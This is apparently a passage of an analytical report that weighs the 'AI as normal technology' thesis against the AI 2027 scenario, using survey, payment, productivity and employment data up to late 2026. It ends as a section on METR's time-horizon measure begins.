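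The earliest evidence to separate the two camps might come from inside AI companies, where outsiders cannot easily see it. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine having full access to records of how these companies use their own systems. He said that if the records showed AI rapidly gaining authority across many kinds of work, such as leading teams, handling procurement and moving significant amounts of money, this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. In the joint statement, both camps called for companies to publish more about their capabilities and safety incidents, and for stronger protection of whistleblowers. They also wrote that they were still working together on metrics for telling which of the two futures was approaching. Unless companies disclose how much of their research AI directs, a self-improvement loop could be well under way before outsiders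 had the evidence to recognise it.

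## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies did?

The two camps disagree about how fast AI is spreading, even though outsiders can see how the public uses AI much better than they can see inside AI companies. In 2025 the AI Futures Project wrote that AI appears to be "the fastest-spreading technology ever". Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they completely disagreed. They also noticed that each side was becoming more confident in its view as more evidence came out.

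Much of the disagreement comes from treating three measures as one: how many people use AI, how intensively they use it, and how much they pay for it. AI could be well ahead of the personal computer (PC) in number of users even if those users don't use it much.

### How many people use it

The best American evidence on how many people use generative AI comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In August 2024 they surveyed over 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 through the Real-Time Population Survey, which is conducted online and modelled on the government's Current Population Survey. According to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*, they defined generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and gave ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Nearly 40% of respondents had used it. Among those with jobs, 28%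 used it at work and nearly 33% elsewhere, according to a Harvard Gazette (2024) interview with Deming.

By the same account, the internet had reached 20% of the public after two years and the PC after three, the earliest point for which researchers have PC data. Bick, Blandin and Deming count from each technology's first mass-market product. In the working-paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they found that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC, and that its overall use had grown faster than that of either the PC or the internet. In the version published in *Management Science* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), they put use in late 2024 at 45% and found that AI had spread faster than the PC at work too.

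The survey has continued every quarter. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a data series hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows use rising from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Measuring growth from the 40% in the early headlines overstates it by almost five points, which come from a change in the estimate, not from new users. The series shows no plateau, and its latest quarterly rise, 3.9 points, is its largest by a small margin.

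These figures count anyone who says they use generative AI, for their job or outside it, however rarely. A Census Bureau household survey from June 2025, summarised in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), gives some idea of how light that use can be. 57% of adults reported that someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months, most often to search for information. Only 4.5% reported using it in place of hiring a person.

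Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison with the PC is unfair, because a PC was expensive and a chatbot can be free. Their guide contrasts AI with the internet in the 1990s. At first, the price of a computer put people off, and they tried the internet at work or at a friend's house. By the time they bought a machine, they knew roughly what to do with it. The connection was still slow and there were few websites, so use grew gradually along with the network. With AI, a new capability reaches everyone at once, and people have to decide straight away whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why the spread of AI feels like a tsunami. They concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion faster, but only slightly.

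Chatbots spread quickly partly because earlier technologies had already given most of their users a screen and an internet connection. This explains AI's lead but doesn't remove it, and future models will have the same advantage. However, buying equipment was only one of the delays in the spread of PCs and electricity, and we can't tell from user counts whether the others have shrunk.

### ChatGPT's first two months

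The most popular evidence for rapid adoption is a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart the most misleading item in the debate.

They first object to the choice of companies on the chart. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are of little use to people whose friends have not joined, so these networks start slowly, while ChatGPT was useful to its first user. Spotify began as an invitation-only service, and Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and required a subscription. Some products without these handicaps grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, including the game Pokémon Go and Threads, a social network that drew its first users from Instagram but later turned out to be "something of a dud".

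They also object that the chart stops after two months, a period that captures curious people who will try anything in the news. A year later, according to the guide, ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million users to 200 million, so growth had slowed sharply. Two months is also too short for people to rearrange their work around a tool.

They are right about the chart. A record set in two months is evidence that a product was easy to try and heavily publicized, and both camps accept that ChatGPT was. Their point about the later slowdown is less convincing. A product that doubles its users in its second year is still growing quickly by most standards, and American surveys have since recorded steady growth through the middle of 2026, more than three years after the launch, so generative AI did not fade after an early surge as Threads did.

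### How much of the working day it reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay answered the 40% headline with a calculation. Narayanan also put it on a World Bank slide under the heading "Adoption happens at human speed". Because most people used AI infrequently, it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The essay converted this into a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saves a quarter of the time in the hours it assists:

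gain in labour productivity ≈ share of working hours assisted × share of that time saved

- Low estimate: 0.5% × 25% = 0.125%
- High estimate: 3.5% × 25% = 0.875%

Out of every 1,000 hours worked in the United States, people used AI in between 5 and 35, and it saved them between 1 and 9 hours.

FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the newest wave of the same survey, for the second quarter of 2026, AI assisted 6.3% of working hours. At the essay's 25% rate of saving, that gives a saving of about 1.6%, nearly twice the top of the original range. Part of the difference comes from method. The first estimates of the share of hours were wide ranges, and Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) had already revised theirs to between 1% and 5% in a June 2025 draft. The quarterly series gives single figures, so the like-for-like change is from its first figure, 4.1% in 2024, to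 6.3%, a rise of about half in a little under two years.

The assumed saving of 25% may also be too low. Respondents' estimates of the time AI saves them added up to 2.2% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, or about 35% of the time they spent working with AI. In 2024, the estimated savings were 1.6% of all working hours and work with AI took up 4.1%, so the saving was 39%. By the workers' own estimates, then, an hour of work with AI saves no more time than it did two years earlier, even though the models have improved enormously. Total savings have grown because people use AI for more hours. However, these figures can't replace statistics on output, because people are poor judges of time saved and a saved hour raises output only if the worker does something useful with it.

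Most of the extra hours came from extra users. The share of workers who had used AI for their job in the previous week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% over roughly the same period. Dividing hours by users suggests a much smaller rise in each person's use. If weekly users work average hours and account for nearly all the AI-assisted time, they used AI for about 14.5% of their working time in 2024 and 16% in 2026. In a 40-hour week, that is an increase from a little under six hours to a little over six.

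Other surveys suggest that even six hours may be too high. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. Executives do different work from their staff, so this figure and the six-hour one can both be right. A Gallup poll of 23,717 American employees in February 2026 found that half used AI in their jobs and 28% did so daily or weekly (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*).

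In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026), Bick and his co-authors also asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed. They then asked those who used AI at work which of these tasks it regularly helped with. They describe AI use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks have AI use above 50% among the workers who perform them, and no task exceeds 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, such as information security, different workers use it for different tasks.

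Some gaps between what AI could do and what people use it for look like the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A common method, which estimates from a job's content how much of it AI could assist, predicts that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but 16.8% do. The economists point to sensitive records, privacy rules and the cost of errors in such work. Yet 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the predicted share, perhaps because nobody stops them from finding their own uses for it.

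Age, education and sex have little to do with who uses AI. Experience matters more. People who have used AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks, and people whose jobs suit it are more likely to use it at home. The economists' interpretation is that learning to use AI takes effort, but what people learn in one setting helps them in others. This supports the thesis's account of adoption, in which learning takes time. It is also a reason to expect people to use AI more extensively, since most of today's users will soon have years of practice.

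ChatGPT's "reasoning" models, also called "thinking" models, show how quickly one kind of delay can disappear. Narayanan cited daily use of under 1% among free users, but that figure predates August 2025, when GPT-5 introduced a switch that automatically chose a suitable model for each question. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that use of thinking models then rose dramatically, so the earlier figure is out of date.

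They regard the episode as support for their view, since a better product changed behaviour, not a more capable model. That is fair, but it also weakens the figure as evidence that habits change slowly. OpenAI started choosing when to use a thinking model, so users didn't have to spend a year learning to do it themselves. An adoption gap that looked like human inertia turned out to be mostly the result of a badly designed menu. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap also comes from product design, which is easier to fix than obstacles like the privacy rules a medical secretary must follow.

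### Why surveys of firms disagree

Workers can use a chatbot even if their employer hasn't adopted AI, so economists measure adoption by firms separately. The main American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The share of firms that reported using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026).

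During those two years, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the last phrase to "any of its business functions". The measured share immediately jumped to 17%, though firms had not changed their behaviour. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) uses European data to explain why. Among EU firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales and 31% in organising the business. Under the old wording, a company whose marketing staff drafted every advertisement with ChatGPT could truthfully have answered no.

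Since 19 October 2026, the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. It changed the name because of a presidential executive order, as the programmer Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The new name seems to have made little difference to the results. In *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, reported use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% at the start of October 2026. The first two surveys with the new wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%, the second for the two weeks to 1 November.

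The share of American firms using AI rose by about 40% in eleven months, which is fast but close to what firms had expected. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual share was slightly higher.

Short-term movements in this survey are a poor guide to the trend. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use at the largest companies appeared to be falling. Willison's updated chart, which averages six surveys at a time, shows AI use at companies with at least 250 employees rising from about 30% in February 2026, under the broader question, to 40.7% by October.

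Surveys run by companies and central banks report much higher shares, and headlines often compare the figures as if they measured the same thing. The main examples in the table come from the Census Bureau and two comparisons of sources, the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). One of the figures is based on payments by customers of Ramp, a platform businesses use to manage spending.

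| What counts as adoption | Whose share | Result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | All US firms with employees, each counted once | 25.0% | To 1 November 2026 |
| The same, with each firm counted by its number of employees | US employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Paid for an AI product or service during the month | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | 55.9% | September 2026 |
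| An executive reports that the firm uses AI | US employment | 78% | November 2025 |
| A respondent reports regular use in at least one function | Organisations in 97 countries, in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey | Nearly 90% | May to June 2026 |

Estimates of AI adoption differ partly because some count every firm equally and others weight firms by their number of employees. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Suppose a town has one company of 300 people that uses AI and nine shops of five people each that do not. Then 10% of the town's firms use AI, but 87% of its workers are employed by a firm that does.

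Allen thinks differences in samples and in what the surveys count explain most of the gap between the Census figure of 18% at the end of 2025 and the executives' 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's survey answers by employment, which raises the share from 18% to 32%. Weighting alone therefore closes less than a quarter of the gap.

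The rest must come from how the question is worded and who answers it. Managers in the European survey hear a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition, and one who would answer no to a general question about AI may recognise something on the list. The St. Louis Fed economists used the European pattern to estimate what American firms would have reported in early 2025 if asked about AI for any purpose. They got 34%, twice what the Census Bureau later found with its single question. Executives may know more about their company than whoever fills in a Census form, and about one in ten Census respondents do not know whether their firm uses AI. But Allen adds that senior leaders may also feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency. McKinsey's respondents are also unusual, since 36% of them work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

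The Census survey is the most useful of these for judging speed, because it represents all firms and repeats the same question often enough to show a trend. The 90% figure reasonably describes the share of large organisations in which somebody regularly uses AI for something. It doesn't measure how much of business AI has transformed, and the gap between 25% and 90% is not evidence for either side.

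### What customers pay

The AI Futures Project prefers to measure willingness to pay rather than hours of use, and argues that willingness to pay is growing at a historic pace. This is the critics' best counter-evidence. A count of users includes people who try a free chatbot and gain nothing from it, whereas a firm that keeps paying every month presumably gets something in return. And if a lawyer pays for a tool that finds the decisive precedent in ten minutes, revenue reflects the tool's value better than minutes of use do.

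More than half of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying for AI by September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The figure had been 46.6% when Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argued that spending records were more reliable than the Bureau's "confusing econ-speak". Payments have grown among businesses of every size. The share paying OpenAI levelled off after 2025, but growth at Anthropic accelerated sharply in early 2026 and made it the most widely paid-for provider in the index. Large numbers of paying customers moved to a rival product within months, which suggests that they were not simply paying for subscriptions they had forgotten to cancel.

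Ramp's index counts the businesses that pay for AI, not how much they spend. It covers only Ramp's customers, who may differ from other businesses, and it misses free tools that staff use and AI features built into other software. Benaich points out that a payment doesn't show that anyone uses the product.

Total revenue would capture the amounts, but it has a different weakness as a measure of spread because a few heavy buyers can produce most of it. In an invented economy of 100 firms, five software companies each spend $1 million a year on AI and the other 95 firms spend $10,000 each. If the software companies raise their spending tenfold and the others don't change theirs, AI revenue grows more than eightfold, from about $6 million to about $51 million, with no new adopters.

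Some evidence suggests that the real economy looks somewhat like this. Allen suggests that the volume of AI use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might alone justify the investment boom. In Ramp's data, the information sector, which includes software, has had the highest share of firms paying for AI since 2023. Computing jobs top the St. Louis Fed's list of occupations by AI use. An agent that writes code for hours also uses far more computing power than a chatbot polishing an email, and providers often charge by usage. Revenue can therefore rise sharply even if work in most offices changes little.

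This reply is a good answer to the claim that AI is spreading through the whole economy at record speed. It is less reassuring about the scenario in *AI 2027*, which depends mainly on adoption inside AI laboratories. Writing software is a large part of AI research, so if customers are paying most for AI that writes code, the money is concentrated close to where trouble would start on the abnormal-technology view. To tell the two readings apart, AI companies would have to publish their revenue by industry and the share from their largest customers. Rapid growth in what insurers, builders and hospitals pay would count against Narayanan and Kapoor in a way that growth in coding does not.

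### Ordinary learning at an unusual speed?

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology studies, thinks the fuss about speed has distracted people from how familiar the process is. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the published version of Vinsel's remarks to a conference of historians in November 2026, calls the adoption of generative AI so far "totally normal, and boring even". The argument draws on a century of sociology, from William Ogburn to Everett Rogers, in which technology spreads through information and learning. In this account, hype leads people to experiment, and a few early adopters show their colleagues what is possible. The colleagues then try it and keep what works. Most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to explain, and they stop using what doesn't work.

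In the same talk, Vinsel acknowledges that AI tools are now known to be useful for historical research. Vinsel also distinguishes people who choose to use a tool from those whose managers impose it, and counts the manager as the adopter in the second case.

The survey evidence fits this account well. Bick and his co-authors found that workers learn by using AI and carry the skill from one task to another, much as Vinsel's sociologists would expect. But Vinsel describes how adoption happens without measuring how long it takes. An ordinary process can run quickly if the tool is free and heavily publicized and everyone already owns the equipment. The abnormal-technology view does not depend on people learning in a new way before strong AGI arrives, so Vinsel's argument weakens the hype around today's products more than it weakens the forecast in *AI 2027*.

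Generative AI has gained users faster than the PC or the internet did, as the AI Futures Project says, though these surveys cannot establish its claim about every technology in history. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections explain this lead but do not reverse it. The lead should not move anyone far towards either view, because cheap and instant access would produce it whether or not AI later transforms the economy. Payments favour the critics somewhat more, since they are growing among businesses of all sizes, but without a breakdown of who spends how much, they are weak evidence of how broadly AI has spread.

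The two views make different predictions about how intensively people will use AI, and so far Narayanan and Kapoor's has been more accurate. Around 94% of working hours in the United States still involve no generative AI. The comparison with the PC doesn't show whether this adoption is slow by historical standards, because it counts users rather than hours.

Seven quarters of data are also too few to show where the share of working hours that AI assists is heading. If the share keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year as it has since 2024, it will reach half in about 2061. That would be 39 years after ChatGPT's release, and American manufacturing took about as long to get half its power from electricity after the first generating stations opened. If the share instead keeps growing by the same percentage each year, about 28%, it will reach half in about 2034. Both projections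 fit the figures published so far, but by the middle of 2029 they will have diverged to roughly 10% and 13% of working hours.

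## Has AI changed productivity or employment yet?

By mid-2026, American workers estimated that AI was saving them 2.2% of their working hours. If they turned all of that time into extra output, labour productivity (output per hour worked) would be about 2% higher than without AI. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is roughly 0.6 percentage points of growth a year. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons, so a gain of this size would be hard to detect in national statistics.

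Both sides of this debate expected the statistics of 2026 to look fairly ordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor expect modest gains each year for decades, while the AI 2027 team expects a radical break, but only around the arrival of strong AGI in the 2030s. A small effect on productivity or employment by now therefore does little to show which view is right. A large effect would have surprised both sides, though it would have counted more against the normal-technology thesis.

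In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) contrast two numerical forecasts from outside the two camps. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that over ten years AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined). The effect Amodei predicted would be obvious in national data, but Acemoglu's would be too small to detect.

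### The computer's long delay

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the productivity paradox. Intel had sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971 and IBM had launched its PC in 1981, yet American output per hour grew by only about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s. Growth rose to nearly 3% a year around 1995, about 14 years after the PC's launch, and slowed again after about 2004.

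The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed the "productivity J-curve" as one explanation for such delays. Firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new general-purpose technology, and official statistics mostly don't count the results of this early spending as investment.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of output a year, or $10 million in total. The firm adopts AI and assigns ten of them to spend a year cleaning up records, redesigning procedures and training colleagues. The other 90 produce $9 million, so measured output per worker falls by 10%, even though the ten have built something valuable. The next year all 100 return to ordinary work and each produces 15% more than before, or $11.5 million in total. Measured productivity rises by 28%, which overstates the improvement, just as the first year's figure understated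 it. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J.

The J-curve is a sensible account of the computer case, but it is weak as a forecast, because the statistics would be flat whether the gains were on their way or never coming. To tell which is true, researchers have to look for the reorganisation itself. Humlum and Vestergaard did this by surveying Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI even where their employer did nothing to promote it, and the share was about 17% where the employer did promote it. The new tasks included checking AI's output and writing policies for its use.

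Humlum and Vestergaard regard this combination of wide adoption, heavy investment and no measurable benefit as typical of the bottom of a J-curve. That may be right for the policies, which a firm writes once and then benefits from. But checking AI's output may take up workers' time permanently without ever leading to a gain.

### Productivity through the third quarter of 2026

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. Annual growth was 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to a summary of the official figures by the exchange operator CME Group.

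Productivity growth has not risen along with the use of AI. It was fastest in 2024, when AI assisted about 4% of working hours, and slower in 2026, when better models assisted more than 6%. This makes it harder to credit AI with the growth in 2024, though something else could have hidden a gain from AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put average growth at 2.2% a year over the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019. That is faster than in the 2010s, when growth was about 1.5% a year, but nearly half of the current cycle came before ChatGPT.

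Single quarters are even less informative. Productivity grew at an annualised rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, meaning it would have risen 5.2% over a full year at that pace. The rate was 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and 3.6% in the third, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing, the rate that quarter was just 0.3%.

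Revisions make a small effect of AI even harder to detect. In March 2026 the Bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing output. This revision and the addition of fourth-quarter 2025 data raised average productivity growth over the business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. The latest figure will probably rise too, because the Bureau published it on 5 November, before the government raised its estimate of economic growth in the same quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% on 25 November (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If hours stay the same, the extra output would add two or three tenths of a point to yearly productivity growth, perhaps bringing it to 2.4%, still well below the growth of 2024.

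### Building data centres is not the same as using AI

Much of AI's contribution to a growth rate of 4.3% comes from building and equipping data centres, so the rate alone doesn't show that AI is transforming the economy. A new data centre adds to gross domestic product (GDP) when a company builds it, whether or not anyone uses the AI that runs there. Using AI mostly adds to GDP through what businesses produce with it. For example, a law firm's chatbot subscription is a business expense, so total output rises only if the firm produces more legal work or produces it at lower cost.

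Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, according to the first estimate, reported by Wiseman (2026) in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. Investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4%, and investment in software at a more ordinary 9.6%. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes the growth in investment almost entirely to AI.

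Business investment makes up about a seventh of American GDP, so its 12.7% growth contributed roughly 1.8 percentage points, or about half of the 3.4% first reported. That figure overstates what the AI boom added, because the country imports many of the chips. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported equipment, GDP rises by only $30 million because the national accounts subtract imports. The economist James Hamilton makes the same point in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), where he calls AI's net contribution "more modest". He found that the main change from the previous quarter was in inventories, goods that firms had produced but not yet sold.

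Nobody can give an exact share, since the national accounts have no separate line for data centres. The indirect effects are also hard to add up. Baker argues that AI also lifted consumer spending, because rising share prices made shareholders feel richer. But he also notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, as AI projects compete for construction workers. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, also reports that data centres crowded out home building, though Wiseman blames high mortgage rates for the fall in housing.

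The AI investment boom shows how much investors expect from AI, and it supplies the computing power that the scenario in *AI 2027* requires. But it is poor evidence that AI has already made other businesses more productive. It can even make productivity figures harder to interpret, because a surge in construction and equipment raises output per hour if it adds proportionally more output than hours.

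### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Employment statistics have an advantage over productivity statistics because researchers can compare the workers most likely to be affected by AI with everyone else. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made the best-known comparison in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, using records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, split them into five equal groups, and compared employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

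Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers they had in 2022, the more exposed occupations had 89 in June 2026 and the less exposed had 110. The researchers report a gap of 19%, because 89 is 19% less than 110. Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs in exposed occupations.

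The gap for young workers has grown to 19%, from 15% in the data through July 2025. The paper's first version gave a headline figure of 13%, but that came from a different method, so comparing the 13% and 19% figures exaggerates the change. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and the losses are concentrated in jobs where people mainly hand tasks over to AI rather than use it for help.

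The main rival explanation is that employment in these occupations would have fallen anyway, because technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and the Federal Reserve then raised interest rates. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why the fall is concentrated at entry level. The gap has also kept growing long after rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs.

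*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) acknowledges that its data cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused. Accounting for education shrinks the gap. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT.

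A Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in government records, which makes it less likely that ADP's unusual sample produced the whole result. It also found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. The immediate fall weakens the case that AI was the cause, because in September 2023 fewer than 4% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, but few could have replaced junior staff with it within months.

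### What happened at firms that adopted AI

If AI caused the fall, it should be largest at the firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could check this because Statistics Denmark matched the answers to their surveys with official records of each worker's pay, hours and employer. Their latest survey, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after chatbots arrived, and did the same for workplaces.

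The difference in earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said AI saved them a lot of time. This may be partly because 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. Adopters were somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few switched to noticeably change the average.

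Humlum and Vestergaard first circulated the study in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In the March 2026 version, they address the American finding about young workers. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for the fall. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed young workers at about the same rates as other workplaces.

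This is a serious problem for the simplest explanation, in which a firm buys AI and then stops recruiting graduates, but it does not rule out every effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors point out that comparing adopters with other firms can miss effects that reach both groups. A translation agency without AI may hire fewer juniors because a rival with AI has taken its customers, and a cautious employer may freeze recruitment before buying AI. Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may differ from other firms in ways that hide an effect.

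The larger limitation is that the Danish records end in December 2024, so the study covers two years of chatbots but not the agents of 2025 and 2026. The American gap widened after that date. Extending the Danish comparison to the end of 2026 would do more to settle the question than another year of payroll data without information on who uses AI.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest headline number of 2026 is an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had continued on its 2005 to 2019 trend. It comes from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) chart the gap between the about 33.4 million jobs projected from that trend and the actual number of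 about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 4.5%.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs, so more than half of these 1.5 million jobs were never created. The researchers write that firms are failing to hire people rather than laying them off, which matches the American payroll data. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

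The estimate depends heavily on how fast white-collar employment is assumed to grow without AI. Lowering the assumed growth after 2019 by half a percentage point a year removes about 1.1 million of the missing jobs. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The fall also began only five months after ChatGPT's release, which raises the same doubt about timing as the Census Bureau's result. The 1.5 million figure is best read as the size of a slowdown that has not yet been explained, though AI may be part of the cause.

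None of these findings is close to what Amodei described, although his forecast runs to 2030. At its average rate of decline since 2022, employment of young Americans in exposed occupations would halve by about 2044. A decline that slow would fit the normal-technology thesis even if AI caused all of it, but a sharp acceleration before 2030, concentrated in firms that use AI agents, would not fit.

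### How fast would be faster than computing and electricity?

Comparing AI with earlier technologies requires a rate of productivity growth and a length of time. *Frozen job ladder*, by economists at the Canadian bank RBC, uses the spread of computers and the internet as its benchmark, with productivity growth above 3% a year. Growth was that fast in the best years of the boom, but averaged slightly less over the whole decade. Electricity brought faster growth, of more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, but only in manufacturing, and measured as output relative to labour and capital combined. A decade of 5% annual productivity growth in the software industry would therefore have a precedent.

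For the whole American economy, a reasonable threshold is growth in output per hour that averages more than 4% a year for five years, which neither electrification nor the computer boom sustained. Five years is long enough to smooth out unusual quarters and the jump that often follows a recession, when firms increase output before they rehire. Output per hour would rise by 22% over five years at 4% annual growth, compared with 16% at the pace of the computer boom and 11% at the 2.1% recorded in 2026.

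To raise growth from today's rate to that level, AI would have to add about two percentage points to annual growth. That would mean saving workers a further 2% of all their hours each year, about as much as they say it has saved them in total so far.

GDP is less reliable for this purpose because it also grows when people work more hours or companies build more data centres. It grew by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s, when the workforce was expanding quickly. A GDP threshold would have to be higher, perhaps 6% a year for five years, and should exclude recovery from a slump.

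Growth could also be normal in size but unusually early. Suppose productivity growth rose to 3% in 2027 and stayed there for a decade. That would match the computer boom, but it would begin five years after ChatGPT, while the computer boom began 14 years after the IBM PC. Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about the scale of the change and too cautious about its speed. They could reply that the delay should be counted from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, which would make it 15 years. Both camps would need to agree on a starting date before the growth arrives.

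Slow growth cannot be strong evidence against the abnormal-technology view until strong AGI exists. If strong AGI, as both camps define it, did exist and American productivity still grew by less than 3% a year over the following decade, the radical break that the AI Futures Project predicts would not have happened.

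## Have AI's abilities passed the limits the thesis expected?

AI has kept improving, so a lack of technical progress cannot explain its small effect on productivity so far. On two widely cited measures, the best systems of November 2026 are far ahead of those of early 2025, and they have improved faster than the older trend. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for rapid progress, so the pace alone does not count against them. But they also predicted limits on two abilities in their essay, and both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029.

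### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant for real work.

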